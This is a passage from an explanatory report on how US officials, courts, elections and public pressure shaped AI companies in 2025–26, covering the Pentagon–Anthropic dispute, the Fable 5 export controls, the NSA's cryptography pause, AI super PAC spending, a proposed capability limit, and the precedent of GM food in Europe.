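- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In effect, it would write the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from two Democratic representatives and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people in ways the developers did not intend. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

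None of these bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and it is, compared with the House vote of May 2025. The election may have contributed, since members of Congress had just watched Democrats use that vote in advertisements. But opposition to pre-emption was already strong. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter with many other organisations asking the Senate for binding safety standards and for the states' right to go further. The letter cited whistleblowers' accounts and a series of incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents. Those events could have moved Congress even if the election had gone the other way.

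Democrats will control both houses from January, but to enact a bill they will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democratic leaders will then decide whether to schedule the votes that Republican leaders did not hold.

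## How do officials press AI companies without passing a law?

In 2025 and 2026, while AI bills were pending in Congress, officials influenced who could use a chatbot, who controlled OpenAI and which models went on sale. They mostly used powers that legislators had granted for other purposes. Officials have six main ways to press AI companies without passing a law.

- Government agencies are large customers, so they can write conditions into their contracts and take their money elsewhere if a company refuses.
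- Investigators can demand documents and testimony. This costs a company money and may expose embarrassing emails, even if nobody ever brings a case.
- Officials can sue under general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers. A settlement may then bind a company to rules that no legislature has voted on.
- Some corporate changes need an official's approval, or at least the official's agreement not to object, which gives the official something to trade.
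- A public letter is cheap to write. It warns the company that an investigation could follow, and gives journalists something to check the company against later.
- Officials can back a bill, or threaten to, so that changing voluntarily looks cheaper than waiting for the law.

The threat of a law works only if the official can also withdraw it. In the earlier worked example, a change costs an invented company $60 million, and a new law would cost it $300 million. Suppose a senator backs the bill and raises its chance of passing from 10% to 35%. If the senator would drop the bill in return for the change, conceding brings the chance back to 10% and saves the company an expected $75 million, so it concedes. If other sponsors would keep pushing the bill and the chance would fall only to 25%, conceding saves just $30 million, so the company does better to wait.

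### Chatbots and children

Each US state has an attorney general, its chief lawyer, who can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Several began with Character.AI, a service where people talked to invented characters. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company. That December, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating how Character.AI and 14 other companies treated minors. In August 2025, after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children.

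On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The company mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators. It also faced lawsuits from several families, and the day before the announcement two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Nobody can say how much each contributed. Its chief executive said minors made up only about a tenth of its users, so the company could afford the change, but the change went much further than adding a warning label.

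The ban did not end the pressure on Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, partly over what had happened before the ban. A company that satisfies one attorney general still has to deal with the others, so it has less reason to concede to any one of them. Attorneys general partly solve this problem with joint letters and settlements.

Officials can get too much credit for what companies do, as OpenAI's case shows. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI promised parental controls on 2 September. Three days later the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users. Their letter came too late to have caused that promise, although OpenAI may have expected the letter. But Bonta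 and Jennings had more leverage than most attorneys general, because OpenAI needed something from both of them.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and its nonprofit board controlled the business it later set up. In December 2024 the company proposed to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. Attorneys general supervise charities' assets, and the nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorney general of either state could have gone to court to stop the plan.

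Delay could have lost OpenAI about $10 billion, because SoftBank could cut its planned investment by that much if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. Public pressure came from a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, which petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets, and from former employees, who wrote to both attorneys general.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. Elon Musk was also suing to block the plan. On 28 October the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead, with conditions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. OpenAI must also tell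 the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These written conditions are binding, unlike the AI principles that Google deleted in 2025. Their weakness is that the people who apply them may not be independent of the company. When the restructuring took effect, almost everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the board of the company it was meant to control. Outsiders also can't tell whether the safety committee would stop a profitable release. Still, the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control without a new law, even though OpenAI had planned to end that control.

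### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It used its purchasing power to press the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept, but it refused on 26 February.

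NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude in either of the disputed ways. The disagreement was therefore over who should decide how Claude could be used. Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

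When the government disliked Anthropic's terms, it did much more than buy from somebody else. President Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which officials more often do to companies they suspect of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). By then, Anthropic could lose more business from its corporate customers than from its Pentagon contract, because many of those customers might also sell to the Pentagon.

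The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March while the case continued. On 27 August she set aside the designation made under the narrower statute. The government had submitted its justification by then, and Lin wrote in her order that "the record is slim". Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Lin found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

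The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

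The majority read the statute as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the military needs. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

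Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, she read it as covering deception, not restrictions that a supplier states openly and enforces. Otherwise, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Even if public pressure from customers and staff got OpenAI or Google to set firmer limits on military use, the Pentagon could then punish the company for them.

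Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not supply something essential and then keep control over its lawful military uses. Voters can also remove a president, but not Anthropic's chief executive. This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier and for keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, as the surviving designation does. It does not justify the original ban on business unrelated to the military.

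Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

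Anthropic had not given in to the pressure. It lost government work but gained some of the users who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The administration was also divided. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

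### The recall of Fable 5

In June 2026 the same administration decided that Anthropic was restricting a model too little. Officials believed they had proof that the safeguards on Fable 5, the company's newest public model, could be bypassed. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* recounts calls in which they first urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Amodei asked for more time and information. Instead, the Commerce Department sent a letter shortly after the calls.

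The letter used export controls, which normally stop sensitive goods from reaching other countries. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or its more capable counterpart, Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of the controls to AI models unprecedented. The department could impose the licence requirement on a single company by notifying it, without writing a general rule. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and forced the company to switch off both models for everyone.

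Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the order was reasonable. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only spoken evidence of one narrow technique, and that other companies' models could also find everything the technique revealed. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

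The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fortune (2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the work. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen the department impose controls on Anthropic after Anthropic asked for more time.

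### The pause in code-breaking research

One of the NSA's jobs is to make and break codes for the US government. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. VandeHei writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the news alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause.

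The public learned of this only in December. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Faisal (2026). In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and said that these posed no immediate threat (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

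The statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that all three companies had already paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Reuters gives more detail, so at least some of the companies probably paused but chose not to say so.

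The three companies had several reasons to agree to the request. Code-breaking earns an AI company little, so agreeing would lose them little revenue, and a company that helped criminals break into bank accounts around the world would face enormous lawsuits. Because the request went to all three, none had to fear falling far behind the others. Altman said on a podcast that the government should make such decisions.

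Reuters reports that the NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and a first look at any important findings. It is unclear whether these would be formal rules, or which agency would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

### What officials gain

Officials have their own incentives, including public approval. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for higher office. Paxton was already running for the US Senate when he opened a second investigation into Character.AI in August 2025. Protecting children is popular with both parties' voters, so it is a good cause for an ambitious official. But officials gain more from announcing a lawsuit than from checking, two years later, whether the company kept its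 promises.

Security officials worry more about blame. An official who lets through a model that then helps someone attack a power grid will be publicly blamed, whereas few people will remember who blocked a harmless model, even though its users lose something. Officials therefore have a reason to be cautious about releases. The same concern for security led the Pentagon to oppose Anthropic's limits, because a commander would be blamed if they stopped the software from working during an operation. Concern for security therefore does not reliably lead officials to make AI safer in general.

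Concern for economic growth can soften an official's demands. When Bonta announced the agreement with OpenAI, he listed the company's commitment to stay in California among the benefits. The Wall Street Journal had reported the month before that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked the restructuring, though the company said it had no plans to leave. Competition with China has mixed effects. Fear of Chinese theft gave the NSA a reason to slow research, but when Lutnick allowed Fable 5 back, he said the aim was to "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

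Some officials may also want to work for these companies later. General Paul Nakasone retired as head of the NSA in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. His move does not show that he had favoured OpenAI, and hoping for an industry job does not necessarily make an official lenient. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the accounting researcher Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill. The evidence was less reassuring for lawyers who moved to firms in Washington. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of officials who deal with AI companies.

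### Does official pressure carry public demand?

In the case of OpenAI's restructuring, nonprofits and former employees made a specific request, elected officials had the power to grant it, and the result partly matched what they had asked for. The chatbot cases are similar, with most of the demand coming from grieving parents and reporters. The attorneys general would have gained much less by acting if the public had not cared.

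The Pentagon's demand came from its own officials, who wanted freedom to use the software as they judged best and would have wanted it regardless of public opinion. Probably few voters in the 2024 election were thinking about the terms on which the military buys chatbots, although officials could claim a mandate from the result. Most members of the public who reacted took Anthropic's side, but they were unusually interested in AI, so their reaction does not show what most Americans thought.

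The request to pause cryptography research is harder to classify because people could not demand a response to a discovery they had not heard of. Still, they would surely have blamed the government if criminals had emptied their bank accounts, and officials who foresee that anger are responding to the public in Arnold's sense. But an agency can easily invent anticipated demand by claiming that people would want whatever it already prefers, and nobody can contradict it while its actions stay secret.

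### Speed and scrutiny

Officials who press companies informally can avoid the public text, hearings, amendments and recorded vote that come with a bill. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If so, officials may be making some of the most important decisions in AI policy without telling voters what standard they apply. They might be too strict with a company they dislike and too easy on one whose owner supports the president, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

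Courts offer some protection, but only if someone sues. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The Pentagon's formal designations led to two lawsuits and long published opinions, but the NSA's request left no order for a judge to examine. A company that has agreed to a request and hopes to get its next model through the same agency is unlikely to complain.

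The argument for acting without a law is that legislation can be far too slow. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market within hours, and Anthropic reportedly paused its cryptography work two months before the public knew there was a problem. By contrast, one of the bills now before Congress would not take full effect until 18 months after it passed. Secrecy can also be necessary, since a public debate about a weakness in encryption would tell attackers where to look before banks had time to replace the encryption. Despite the comparison with a secret regime, VandeHei calls the handling of the cryptography findings "smart, proactive thinking".

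These reasons justify delaying an explanation, but not withholding it altogether. The NSA could keep the details of a mathematical weakness secret and still disclose how many models it has held back, under what authority and for how long. Anthropic took a similar position after the June order, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could let officials act immediately and require them to justify the decision to a court or a congressional committee within a few weeks.

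## How do AI companies answer public pressure?

An AI company under pressure can change its conduct, make a symbolic concession, try to change people's opinions, or try to change who holds office. A company that changes its conduct incurs C, the cost of conceding in the decision rule above. With the other three responses, it tries to avoid most of that cost while still losing fewer customers and staff, and facing less new regulation, than if it refused.

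Companies are most likely to change their conduct when the demand is precise and easy to meet, as with the wording of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, or when critics control something the company needs. In 2026 New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centres, for one year. The Conference Board's *Rising AI Opposition*, a September briefing for executives, cites an estimate that at least 100 localities had approved pauses of their own. Developers need permission to build in these places, so they have to offer something in return.

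Symbolic concessions suit companies whose critics cannot see whether anything has changed. On 29 September 2026, technology executives had lunch with President Trump, and a voluntary agreement on AI safety followed. Dayen (2026) reports in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg largely devised the agreement, and that it commits the companies only to internal processes and controls, with no role for the government or the public. Dayen is a fierce critic of the industry, but if this description is right, no outsider could show that a company had broken the agreement.

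Persuasion appeals to a company when meeting a demand would mean giving up its main business. It works best on people who have not yet made up their minds. AI companies have not been very good at it. Axios summed up the leading laboratories' message as a warning to get on the AI train or get left behind, and Altman has called Amodei's warnings about job losses "fear-based marketing". The Conference Board recommends that companies talk to communities early and pay for workers' training. Even a company that communicates well will struggle to persuade someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill.

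Trying to change who holds office makes sense for AI companies when the main threat to them is a law, because a few hundred legislators decide whether it passes. Influencing elections is also easier when voters are not following the subject. AI companies' executives and investors tried this on a large scale in 2026.

### The money in the midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. By the end of March 2026, its main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses federal filings. Almost all of this came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben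 Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

The Leading the Future network supports Republicans through a committee called American Mission and Democrats through one called Think Big. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that the network also has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

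Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. That condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, since a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Some OpenAI employees pooled more than $200,000 in July for the Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that also favours regulation. Meta had its own committees for state races in Texas and Illinois, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

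AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, mostly in primaries, according to Citation Needed's tracker, cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation.

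Both sides then became quieter. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

The table shows some of the closer races where the networks spent money. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

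| Race | Network | Spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group | $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost in November |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
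| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000, against the incumbent | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

White's count for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

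### Did the spending backfire?

Five of the six Republicans in the table lost, whichever side of the AI industry backed them, and both Democrats won, so party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Groups with no particular interest in AI saw the same pattern. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses federal filings, shows that only 3% of the general election spending by the largest Republican Senate group went to help winners, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart. Leading the Future would probably have lost most of these races even if AI had been popular with voters.

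There is some evidence that the money also backfired. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Graham over it in the "Data Center Darline" campaign. Before the New York primary, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reported that Bores had gained support since Leading the Future's attacks began. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But he lost, and Public First's $15 million in spending could also explain his earlier gains.

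Most voters had never heard of Leading the Future, so they could not have reacted against it. Only 9% of the 2,035 adults in a Politico poll had heard of it, according to Particle.news' *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million*. Its advertising did little to make it better known. In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly promised that their candidates would fight the Trump administration, and Fortune (2026) reported that they only occasionally mentioned their own industries. Money from an unpopular industry is most likely to hurt a candidate when an opponent tells voters about it, as Andrews did.

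Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, warned against confusing "an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate". Landymore (2026) quotes the warning in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* and cites the local votes against data centres in reply. Those votes are good evidence that people dislike data centres, but they do not show that super PAC money cost anyone a seat. Kovacevich also pointed out that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data centre bans won more often than those who supported them. That comparison is weak too, because it ignores how Democratic each state already was.

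Leading the Future may not have aimed only to win seats. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's influence depends on lawmakers being afraid of it. Fairshake boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that it had spent about half its money on losing candidates. If the $8.1 million spent against Bores persuaded other legislators not to regulate AI, Leading the Future benefited in a way that election results would not show. By December, though, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, so any such fear had not deterred legislators very much.

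The donors seem to have been disappointed. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had been expected to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, but in June he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so and felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt to block regulation. QuitGPT had also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop funding the industry's super PACs, so its campaign may have achieved a little more than it first appeared to. But Brockman's message mentions the effect on staff and the company, so the employees are the more likely cause of his decision.

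### Who pays for the electricity?

OpenAI's promise to pay for its campuses' electricity and grid connections came two days after the midterms, but AI companies had been making similar promises since the start of the year. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and OpenAI said it would pay its own way on energy. Anthropic made a similar promise in February, and in March several large companies signed a White House pledge. The midterms cannot have caused any of these, but an earlier election might have contributed. In November 2025, Georgia's voters removed two members of the commission that sets their electricity rates.

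The companies also had a commercial reason to promise this. Consider a hypothetical campus that will earn $2 billion a year and needs $300 million of new power lines and substations. If paying for them opens the campus two months sooner, the company earns about $333 million extra, which is more than it spent. Companies may also expect officials to make them pay anyway. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain how they would meet growing demand without passing the costs on to other customers.

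A company that pays its own way can still raise other customers' bills, because a large new buyer can push up the market price of electricity. If a region's existing customers use 9,000 megawatts on average and all pay the market price, a new data centre that raises the price from $50 to $55 per megawatt-hour adds about $394 million a year to their combined bills, even if it pays its own bill in full. Anthropic's February promise covered price rises of this kind as well as grid upgrades. Households can therefore tell what a company has promised by checking whether the promise covers only the company's own costs or also the effect on other people's bills.

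### A proposed limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman made a much more ambitious proposal, that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its systems exceeded one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

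Such an agreement needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, where the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pN,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pN)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. In practice, models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

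Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

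Nobody outside OpenAI knows why its leaders made the proposal when they did. The election may have been a reason, but support for slowing down predated it, since a lawsuit in September had already accused the companies' leaders of agreeing to slow down. AI was also advancing unusually fast. On 22 November OpenAI had published its own perplexity record and written that AI might bring an avalanche of further advances as soon as 2027. Three days later, Altman sided with human control in a public argument over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The proposal might have been a response to voters, to alarming results, or to a chance to look more responsible than Anthropic. A draft from before the election would help rule out voters as the reason, but none is public.

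Commercial motives are just as hard to judge. A common limit constrains the first company to reach it and lets the others catch up, so a leader that proposes one may be giving up some of its lead. It may also be protecting itself from being overtaken. Kaplan's objections are technically sound, but Anthropic also has an interest in which measure the industry chooses.

### The legal risk of slowing down together

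An agreement would address the collective action problem described above. But American antitrust law bans competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and people who sue over such an agreement and win can collect three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers face a serious obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to bring a case, and several executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything.

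A signed limit on capability would be easier to challenge in court because the agreement would be in writing, and good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangered the public, but the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for restricting competition. The companies could argue that a safety standard differs from a ban on price competition, but they would be taking a risk.

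Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies face much less antitrust risk when they jointly ask Congress for a law, because the courts generally protect this as petitioning the government. A company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down therefore has a legal reason to prefer regulation to a private agreement.

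### Telling a real concession from a symbolic one

A promise is more likely to be a real concession than a symbolic one if it is specific, requires the company to give something up, can be checked by outsiders, and would be hard to reverse. The table applies these four criteria to OpenAI's data centre compact and its leaders' proposal on capability.

| Question | Paying for data centres' power | Limiting capability |
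|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Mostly, for campuses OpenAI owns and operates | No agreed limit or measure |
| Costly? | Somewhat, but OpenAI says it already pays | Nothing yet, and possibly a great deal later |
| Checkable? | In part, through utilities' public filings | Only with independent testing |
| Hard to reverse? | Yes, once it is in a contract | No |

The compact does fairly well, with one large gap. Its promise does not cover data centres that OpenAI rents, and OpenAI has relied heavily on sites that belong to other companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle. The compact's most valuable part is the financial guarantee against cancelled projects, because a utility that holds one can collect the money even if OpenAI changes its mind or runs short of cash. To check the other commitments, residents would need to see the contracts, and developers often use non-disclosure agreements to keep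 project details private.

The capability proposal fails all four questions for now, which is unsurprising because the invitation is less than a week old. It would be unfair to call it a symbolic concession already, but OpenAI should not get credit for restraint it has not yet shown. If the proposal succeeded, it could still matter far more than the compact, because the questions test how believable a promise is, not how much good it would do.

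OpenAI could make the proposal more credible without waiting for its rivals by setting a limit for its own models and letting an independent evaluator decide whether they had exceeded it. Congress could go further by passing the draft SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would bind every company and avoid the antitrust problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on that part of the bill will be better evidence of what they want than anything they have proposed to each other.

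## When has public pressure changed how a technology was governed?

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on their own limits, but governments set the limits on several older technologies after members of the public demanded them. Genetically modified crops in Europe are probably the closest precedent for what many AI protesters want. Large companies expected the crops to be very profitable, and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous, yet European governments stopped approving new ones within about three years of the first imports. Campaigns over CFCs, nuclear power and nuclear weapons had more mixed results, and the effect of public pressure in those cases is harder to separate from the effects of scientific evidence, cost and governments' own interests.

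### How Europeans turned against GM food

Few Europeans took notice of genetic engineering for two decades after scientists first spliced genes into bacteria in 1973. Activists and Green politicians began to question its safety in the 1980s, and the European Union adopted rules in 1990, but the argument stayed among specialists. In 1996 two British supermarket chains were selling clearly labelled tomato paste made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well.

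Three events then changed the public mood. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. In November the first GM soya arrived from the United States. It was mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it, and Greenpeace launched a campaign across Europe. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

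BSE and Dolly the sheep both affected how people reacted to GM crops, though neither had anything to do with them. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, so people put little trust in official assurances about a new food. France had its own scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, explains that these led people to think that companies and governments would disregard health risks to protect economic interests. Dolly made genetic science look sinister. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, describes how British headlines went from "The World's first" to "Hitler's dream" within a day, as newspapers turned from the cloned sheep to the idea of cloning people.

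Campaigners were ready to use this distrust. In France, environmental groups led the opposition, and a farmers' union and critics of globalisation later joined them. The groups also stood to gain from the issue, which Bonny reports helped to rescue Greenpeace's French branch when it was short of money and losing members. The industry had few defenders. In a 1999 survey, only 25% of French respondents agreed that companies developing biotech products were doing a good job for society, while 51% disagreed.

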